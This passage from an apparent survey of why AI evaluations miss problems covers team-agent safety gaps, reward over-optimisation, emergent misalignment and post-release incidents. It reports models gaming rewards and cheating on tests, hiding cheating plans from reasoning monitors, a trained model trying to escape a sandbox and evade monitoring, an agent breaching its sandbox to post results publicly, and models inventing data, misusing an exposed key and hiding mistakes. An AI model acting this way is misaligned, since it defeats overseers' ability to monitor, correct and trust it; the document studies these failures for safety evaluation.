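*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which no agent had cheated or set a bad example. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of those 28 to meet the first goal, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the goals.

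A single agent built the whole program, while each team had a manager that divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a comparison used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer couldn't have predicted a team's result on either task from the single agent's score, or from the team's result on the other task.

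Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each group member to leave a problem to someone else. They used another model to review the agents' records and found that teams tested the finished program less often, discovered its harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix what they found. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three ways, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence but not proof, since the researchers didn't assign teams to test more or less, and the model reviewing the records had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

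Neither peer review nor a group chat reliably helped the teams. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one programmer became responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The document alone hardly changed how much the teams tested, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious.

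All five models came from Anthropic. Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks where earlier work had found a gap, and they treated the single agent's choice as the standard. The goals conflict, so a team that misses more sepsis cases also saves money. The size of the gap would mean less on a task where agents could satisfy both goals.

### Which conditions occur in use

Neither study measured how often real agents work under these conditions. Suppose that a share q of GPT-4.1 agents facing a faulty test can see an accepted cheat. With Vaid's rates, the proportion that cheat is

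(1 − q) × 9% + q × 86%

This gives about 10% if q is 1%, 17% if q is 10%, and 48% if q is 50%. Vaid's experiments estimate the two rates well on these problems, but q depends on how companies organise their agents and how often their automatic checks accept bad work.

The cheating rates may not carry over to other tasks. Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. On the first problem, cheating spread from 11% of agents to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

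## Experiments that optimise a measured score

Researchers can also optimise a model's score on a fixed test and then measure something else they care about. This is closer to what developers do, since every training run optimises some score. The experiments also show whether anyone could have told from the score alone that something else was getting worse.

### A proxy reward and a "gold" one

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a developer can push a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge answers at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and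 used the gold model to measure the answers' true quality.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The language model stays the same, but the chosen answers become less and less typical of it. KL divergence measures how far they have moved. It is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d from the starting model as its square root:

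d = √KL, where for best-of-n KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

They found that the gold score, measured from the starting model's average, follows a simple curve:

R(d) = d(a − bd)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's flaws offset that rise. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, these distances are 5 and 10. The table adds a less reliable proxy, with b = 0.2, and the number of samples needed to reach each distance.

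| Distance d | Samples per question | True quality, b = 0.1 | True quality, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | −10 |

Reaching peak quality with the better proxy would take more samples than anyone could generate, but with the worse one, quality starts to fall after about 1,400 samples per question, which is easily feasible.

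Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can move it much farther. Here the gold score followed a different formula:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also has to move further from the starting model to get the same improvement, so the distance d isn't a fair way to compare the two methods. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

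They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Over-optimisation can therefore be quite predictable. But the formula predicted the gold score, which a developer usually doesn't have. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall, so anyone watching only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

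### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Picking the highest scorer among noisy candidates makes the winning score too high, but that alone can't explain a fall in true quality. If the noise is independent of true quality and both are normally distributed, a higher score still means a better answer on average.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so either the noise was not of this simple kind or optimisation had found answers that the proxy systematically overrated. Reward models can, for example, overrate long answers, and a model optimised for their scores will then write longer answers whether or not they are better.

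The size of the language model made little difference. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The quality of the proxy mattered more. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how much the data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They proved, for a simplified version of the problem, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

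√(the smaller of log M and KL)

When data is the limit, squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, raises the ceiling by only about 41%. This square-root curve fitted the measured peaks very well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the safer conclusion is that returns diminish very quickly. Aouad and colleagues used only an artificial judge and have yet to test the law with human preferences.

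Some training methods learn directly from comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, with quality judged by GPT-4. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results, but a quadratic in d, the same form as their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in quality is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

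### Over-optimisation in a 2026 model

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied the problem in Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from early 2026. They trained one copy to counsel patients, using a reward model built on clinical psychologists' preferences, and another to write short stories, using one built on readers' preferences. They measured quality with benchmarks that played no part in the reward.

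In both tasks the reward score rose throughout the 200 training steps, while the benchmark score rose and then fell. To try to correct this, the researchers had a second language model check highly rewarded answers for suspicious patterns every five steps and write penalties for them. A third model then applied the penalties.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
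| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. These habits are faults only when they recur across many answers, so a judge or reward model that assesses each answer separately can't detect the problem.

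Language models also scored the counselling benchmark, and the main judge was the same model that wrote the penalties. This could have favoured the remedy, but with another judge, Kimi-K3, scores again fell without penalties (from 3.85 to 3.54) and stayed higher with them.

Developers increasingly replace reward models, where they can, with programs that check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. Baldo and colleagues note that such rewards allow much longer optimisation. These rewards are still proxies if the checker makes mistakes. In one experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the checker initially accepted 69.5% of the models' answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After training on only 320 sampled answers, the checker accepted 99.4% and 2.2% were correct. The same happened with all five random seeds. Before training, the models already gave more wrong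 answers that passed the checker than correct answers, so the experiment shows how quickly training can spread an existing exploit, not how often a model would discover one.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar split in simple game worlds where agents see one reward and researchers also track a hidden safety score. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the safety score, and sometimes lowered it.

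### Equal scores from different models

Even without over-optimisation, a high score may not determine how a model behaves in important respects. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The developer can't use the held-out score to choose between these models, so which one gets built depends on chance.

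Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, the classifiers had almost the same accuracy, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which change the input in a way that users might. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 classifiers will typically be half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The test had 50,000 photographs, so sampling error accounts for only about 0.2 points.

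D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies gave similar results on images from familiar cameras, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. At a hospital with that camera, the model's results would depend partly on the random seed used in training.

Underspecification can still leave some good copies. Some of the classifiers handled pixelation better than others, and a developer who runs the stress test can choose one of those, but only if they think of pixelation first. The networks described earlier, which learned to turn statements into questions, had the same problem because the two rules they might have learned gave the same answers on every training sentence.

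Nobody has trained enough copies of a leading language model to know how much the copies would differ, but developers routinely produce several variants in the later stages of training, which take less compute. If they choose between these variants using a score that is about the same for all of them, they leave the rest of the model's behaviour to chance.

### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

Some side effects are systematic enough to measure as a trade-off. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher at Oxford trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to answer more warmly and empathetically. The training examples changed the tone of the original answers but kept their content. The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with right answers.

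The warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher on average. The increase was nearly 9 points on medical questions and 5 on trivia. It grew to about 12 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained models to be colder, using the same conversations. The colder models did not lose accuracy in the same way, so warmth itself is the likely cause. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and only the smallest did much worse. A developer who tracked only warmth and those tests would have thought that the change did no harm.

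The experiment used supervised training on rewritten examples, so it can't show how much reliability a company loses when it makes a chatbot friendlier by other methods. A developer could also train for warmth and accuracy together. The experiment does show that making a chatbot friendlier can reduce its reliability and that the usual tests can miss the loss. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal for GPT-4o, which the next section returns to, pushed the model in a similar direction.

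### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger side effect when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant gave the user insecure code without saying so. The examples were only about programming and didn't discuss ethics. On eight ordinary questions the researchers had selected, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that in some of these answers the model told a bored user to try expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

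Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment", using "emergent" in its looser sense. The result is not evidence for or against a threshold in model size. On a broader set of preregistered questions, the model misbehaved about 6% of the time. The rate on the eight questions therefore overstates how often it misbehaved in general, but 6% is still far above the original model's rate.

In the most informative control, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model learned to write the same code but stayed well behaved elsewhere, so the code alone can't have caused the broad effect. The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant writing the code.

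Later studies have found very different rates of misaligned answers. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even from some small models. Craig Dickson (2025) trained newer open models on insecure code and measured a rate of 0.68%, against 0.07% before training. A hundred-question test would probably miss this increase, although it is about tenfold. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the model, the data and the questions.

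A 2026 experiment at Anthropic gives a reason to doubt that narrow training always has broad effects. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude in environments where earlier models had found ways to cheat. *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that they used 80 such environments and that the resulting model tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, change its own reward function and evade monitoring. Anthropic's production models did none of this in the same tests.

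Yet this model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, behaved no worse than an ordinary Claude in conversations unrelated to hacking or grading. Astral Codex Ten reports that it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would help with such things if the prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was plainly visible. Its misbehaviour had spread from some graded tasks to others, but not to conversation in general. One possible explanation, suggested by Betley and colleagues' security class experiment, is that a model need not become malicious if it has an innocent reason for what it does. Nobody has confirmed this.

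*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) helps separate the effect of cheating from the effect of learning to code. Its test problems can be passed only by cheating, because their tests conflict with the instructions. The experiment used two models with trained characters, one whose rules were simply assigned and one whose rules were grounded in values. After training that rewarded cheating, the first model cheated 52% of the time on one set of these problems and the second 13%. After ordinary coding training, the first cheated 0.5% of the time and the second 6.4%. Ordinary training therefore caused much less cheating, but sometimes still caused some.

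Developers could not have relied on ordinary coding scores to detect the cheating. When the researchers repaired the conflicting tests, the models trained to cheat scored higher than before on one benchmark and lower on another.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often reveals cheating. Developers can use it to measure cheating, but they may also be tempted to train against it. In *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired*, Landymore describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4o read another model's reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. GPT-4o detected these plans well, partly because the other model often wrote things like "Let's hack". When OpenAI penalised such plans during training, the model still cheated but stopped writing the plans down, so GPT-4o could no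 longer detect them.

Google later did something similar by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google published its account in October 2026 with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes these figures from the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

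Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and the 26% rise applies to all of them. Then 11 were silent and 89 were open. At the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled and open ones fallen by only a tenth, so most of the 61% drop would come from the model writing less about each hack. A developer tracking those terms would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

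In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the reward no longer took the reasoning as input, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that it made the model cheat more, because training on flawed tasks can increase cheating without any penalty on reasoning. The result also comes from a small run, and a larger model or a different penalty could produce different rates.

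Google's policy is to avoid training against its monitors so that it can still monitor the model's reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's blog review of the model's documents, quotes this reason and adds that indirect pressure may still be making monitoring harder. Such pressure can arise when habits rewarded in the answer spread to unscored reasoning, as Baldo and colleagues found. Their reward model scored only the finished story, but the share of reasoning that named the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59% by the end of training.

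### Whether more metrics would catch these effects

All the side effects described here are known because somebody measured them, so developers could argue that the remedy is to measure more. The counselling benchmark gives this some support. It revealed a decline that the reward model's scores did not show. Its scores for separate qualities also showed where to look, since the largest fall, from 3.29 to 2.52, was in the score for repetitive and formulaic replies.

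Side effects that appear in many situations should be easier to find than those that appear in few, much as a short test can miss a low success rate. A developer who tests 50 situations chosen at random will almost certainly find a side effect that appears in 10% of all situations, but has about a 61% chance of missing one that appears in 1%. But developers write real tests about problems they already know, so they are more likely to miss an unfamiliar problem than this calculation suggests.

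The experiments contain several such misses. Standard exams barely detected the harm that came with warmth. Hacker Opus would have passed many ordinary safety tests that didn't mention grading. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which matters a great deal for monitoring, but that nobody knew this when Google released the model because there was no benchmark for it yet.

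Developers who only monitor a new metric can keep using it to see what training does to the model, but adding it to the reward also trains the model to score well on it. Baldo and colleagues tested this by adding about 15,000 comparisons to their reward model's training data so that it would penalise the bad habits they had found. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after). When they trained a counselling model against the updated reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits that appeared were new. Penalties that were updated during training worked better, but they too were added only after a habit had appeared, and the benchmark score still fell slightly from its peak.

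Anthropic had a similar experience with a real product. Xataka reports that during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, in February 2026, the model learned to add many caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them. It also wrote comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to check them, and found faults in more than 10% of them. Some of its automatic checks had already flagged real problems, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false positives.

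## Reports of abilities and failures noticed after release

Developers sometimes release models with faults that none of their checks detected. If enough users complain, the developer may publish an account of what it measured before release and why the results looked good. Users also discover abilities in released models, but in those cases developers usually publish less about what they had tested.

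### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

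As described earlier, OpenAI released the update despite some testers' unease because its offline scores and A/B test results were good. OpenAI later suspected that several changes had together weakened the reward signal that limited flattery. These included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data, and one change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's explanation is tentative, since its account doesn't describe a test that removed the changes one at a time.

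The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up ratings. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test of approval will show an improvement whether or not the answers are better. A brief comparison of ratings also can't measure whether someone who likes a flattering answer today will a month later regret the decision it encouraged. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

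OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged it. But the company had no release test for sycophancy and hadn't asked its hands-on testers to look for it. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Their unease turned out to be justified, and OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention. This one case is weak evidence that testers' hunches are reliable, because OpenAI's account doesn't show how often they had felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble.

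OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, added sycophancy tests to its release process, and gave hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early-access stage for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. Its tests had fallen behind how people were using ChatGPT. The company acknowledged that people were using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus.

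### A habit that grew from one version to the next

A sycophancy test can catch sycophancy if it recurs, but it won't reveal an unrelated fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, but no evaluation score dropped. In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch.

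The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI looked for the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The reward used to train this personality tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy personality, so the reward had also affected behaviour it wasn't meant to train.

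Nobody had a reason to count how often OpenAI's models mentioned goblins until people complained. Counting a word is one of the easiest measurements, and OpenAI could see the trend as soon as it looked. By the time the company found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

### Worse answers from the same model

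A model's answers can get worse without retraining, because they also depend on the servers and software that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that affected its Claude models.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| Very unlikely tokens sometimes got high probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
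| The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4 September |

The first bug sent short requests to servers meant for very long texts. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests raised this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code (the company's programming tool) users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Their next messages were then likely to go to the same server, so some people had a series of bad answers while others had none, which made their reports seem contradictory.

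Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations hadn't shown the problem, which can easily happen. Suppose a degraded answer is 20 percentage points more likely to be wrong. If 0.8% of answers are degraded, the average score falls by 0.16 points, too little to detect on a 500-question test with a standard error of about 2 points. If 16% are degraded, the score falls by 3.2 points, about as much as two runs of the test might differ by chance. These figures assume that the test questions go through the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

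Anthropic gives two other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can succeed even after a bad token. The company's privacy rules also restrict when engineers can read conversations that users haven't reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

The third bug was especially hard to find because an earlier workaround had hidden it. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024 for a fault that occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, so one successful test proved little.

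Users noticed a similar decline in Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes. In one of these changes, on 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and they were correct about the direction of the effect. But Anthropic had misjudged which mattered more to users. They preferred the better results, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

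On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff failed to catch the bug, which the company fixed on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting the length of the model's messages, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. Running the broader set earlier might have prevented this problem.

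### GPT-3 and website code

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and then opened it to selected users in a private trial, according to AI Business's *Open AI's GPT-3 language model is blowing minds*. In July, the web developer Sharif Shameem showed that it could turn a request like "a button that looks like a watermelon" into code for a web page. In a post reproduced by AIhub, he said he needed only two written examples to show the model what to do. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* quotes the game programmer John Carmack, who called the discovery that GPT-3 could "sort of write code" almost accidental.

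It is not known whether OpenAI had already tested GPT-3 on code. A prompt with two examples was enough to test for the ability, but someone had to think of trying it. Programming later became a standard benchmark subject.

Shameem's demonstration is good evidence that the ability existed, but it can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly as models grew, because it used only one model. It also can't show how reliable the ability was, because people shared their most impressive results. *Generation Text*, an article about the trial, picked favourites from a list of demonstrations that included Shameem's and an investment memo.

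### The historical ciphers of 2026

In February 2026, Cryptiana (2026), the Japanese patent engineer Satoshi Tomokiyo's website about historical codes, noted that an AI had failed a simple puzzle. The puzzle was a long number whose prime factors, 2 to 13, had the exponents 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1. Read as positions in the alphabet, the exponents spell ENIGMA. By October, Tomokiyo was reporting that since mid-September people had used AI to solve most of the unsolved ciphers on the site's list, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

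One of the first solutions came from the testing company Vals AI at the end of August. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes months of trying to get leading models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success. Claude Fable 5.1 then solved one from 1653 in 44 minutes without help. The cipher consists of two lines of 32 numbers, printed after 32 paragraphs of text. Each number gives the position of a word in the corresponding paragraph, and the first letters of these words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II.

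OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it released the model on 3 September. Within three weeks, Hackaday's *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally* (2026) reported that Astra had apparently solved a German radio message from November 1918. The cipher replaces each letter with a pair of letters, then uses a keyword to rearrange those letters in columns. The solution describes a British ship's movements, which match the known positions of HMS Canterbury.

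Later that month, the engineer Carter Church gave Astra a low-resolution scan of a coded letter from 1809 and a single prompt. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that the letter contains about 1,300 signs of 155 different kinds, with several signs for each common letter of the alphabet. Astra searched online and found a historian's key to 33 of the signs, which nobody had connected with this letter, and used it to work out the rest. The task took six hours. Historians can compare the result with Napoleon's instructions about what the letter should say.

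It is not known whether the developers tested Fable 5.1 or Astra on historical ciphers before release. Astra's system card gives it OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", but that rating concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in computer systems. Some outside researchers had been testing AI on codebreaking. In June, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) published *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, in which they tried GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on encrypted postcards. Most of the postcards used simple ciphers that replace one letter with another, and the AI solved selected typical examples.

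Tomokiyo's list provides better evidence of a rapid change than impressive stories do, because it was in effect an existing benchmark with a previous score of zero: nobody had solved the ciphers on it. But the number of solutions also depends on how many people try, and early successes probably attracted more of them. Church told AFP that many such ciphers sit unattended because historians have more important work. If nobody tried an older model on a cipher, the lack of an earlier solution isn't evidence that the model would have failed.

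Jaff's months of failures with earlier models are closer to a comparison, but the account doesn't say whether those models had the same prompts. Jaff told Fable 5.1 to read about its own achievements in mathematics and to avoid the hardest ciphers, and let it choose one that looked solvable. Jaff also thinks other leading models might have solved this cipher. Both Jaff and Church attribute much of the success to persistence. If they're right, the new ability may have come from combining several that developers already measure, such as searching the web, reading images and working for hours without help. A developer could see good scores for all of these and still not realise that together they were enough to break old codes.

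### Problems found before release

Developers also find serious problems before the public does, sometimes by letting their own staff use a model first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one test only to the messaging service Slack, but the test's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to contain it, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met similar restrictions.

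This is one of the clearer examples of a new ability causing a new failure. A test that recorded only whether a model escaped would have recorded no escapes by the earlier models, even if they were gradually becoming more persistent. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. By then, other participants in the public benchmark had started using the method the model had posted.

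In September 2026 OpenAI published six more reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The incidents came from training and evaluation, and OpenAI's own staff found them, though not always quickly. The following dates come from Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

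| What the model did | Happened | Discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded a data file to a public website so that it could cite it | October 2025 or January 2026 | 25 May 2026 |
| Used an access key that someone had exposed online, then invented the data it couldn't get | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 |
| Told its future self, in a summary of its work, to ignore the developer's messages | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 |

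An ordinary score could easily have missed these incidents. In the first, the model had already found the right answer to a question about lakes, so it would have received full marks under exact match. In the second, a grader who didn't check the source might have accepted the invented figures. To catch such incidents, a developer has to examine the steps the model took, and the delays suggest that OpenAI wasn't yet doing this promptly. The company told Fried and Sabin that its security controls had been inadequate and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

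Another report concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes wrote instructions to itself to hide mistakes from the user. Financial Express dates the discovery to 9 July, but METR (2026) had already published an evaluation of the model on 26 June. METR had noted cheating and concealment, based partly on its own tests and partly on incidents OpenAI had shared. It considered this reassuring, because a company that detects such behaviour should also be able to detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That is reasonable for tendencies a model shows openly, as Sol mostly did, but less convincing for those it hides well.

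### Why published cases can't give a rate

A detailed case report can show that a gap existed between test results and a model's behavior after release, and often how it arose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts are especially useful because outsiders rarely learn what a company's private tests had shown. But counting such reports doesn't show how often tests fail, because problems that developers fix before release seldom become public.

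Published cases can overstate how often tests miss problems. Suppose tests catch 90 of 100 problems before release and miss 10. If developers publish a tenth of the problems they catch, and nine tenths of the missed ones become public, readers will see nine of each. Half the published cases will be failures of testing, although the tests missed only a tenth of the problems. Missed problems that nobody notices have the opposite effect, because they are left out of the count. OpenAI has looked for some of these by having AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and then assess whether the model's behaviour might be the cause.

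OpenAI warns that its six reports don't measure how often such behaviour occurs, according to Mediafax. One report does include rates from training. Monitoring flagged instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, and in 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's. If the monitor worked equally well on both models, this is good evidence that the problem became less common in training, but the rates don't measure how often users would encounter it.

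Developers don't always disclose the problems they know about. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode. Under a framework it published later that month, OpenAI will report straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, though complex cases can take longer. If the company meets these deadlines, its reports should become a less selective record of misalignment, but the framework doesn't cover newly discovered abilities or faulty servers.

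## Comparing tests with live use

To estimate how often a model fails, a developer has to count failures in a sample of ordinary use, because published cases can't show the rate. The sample must be very large if the failures are rare.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. The chance that a tester sees at least one such answer in 1,000 prompts is

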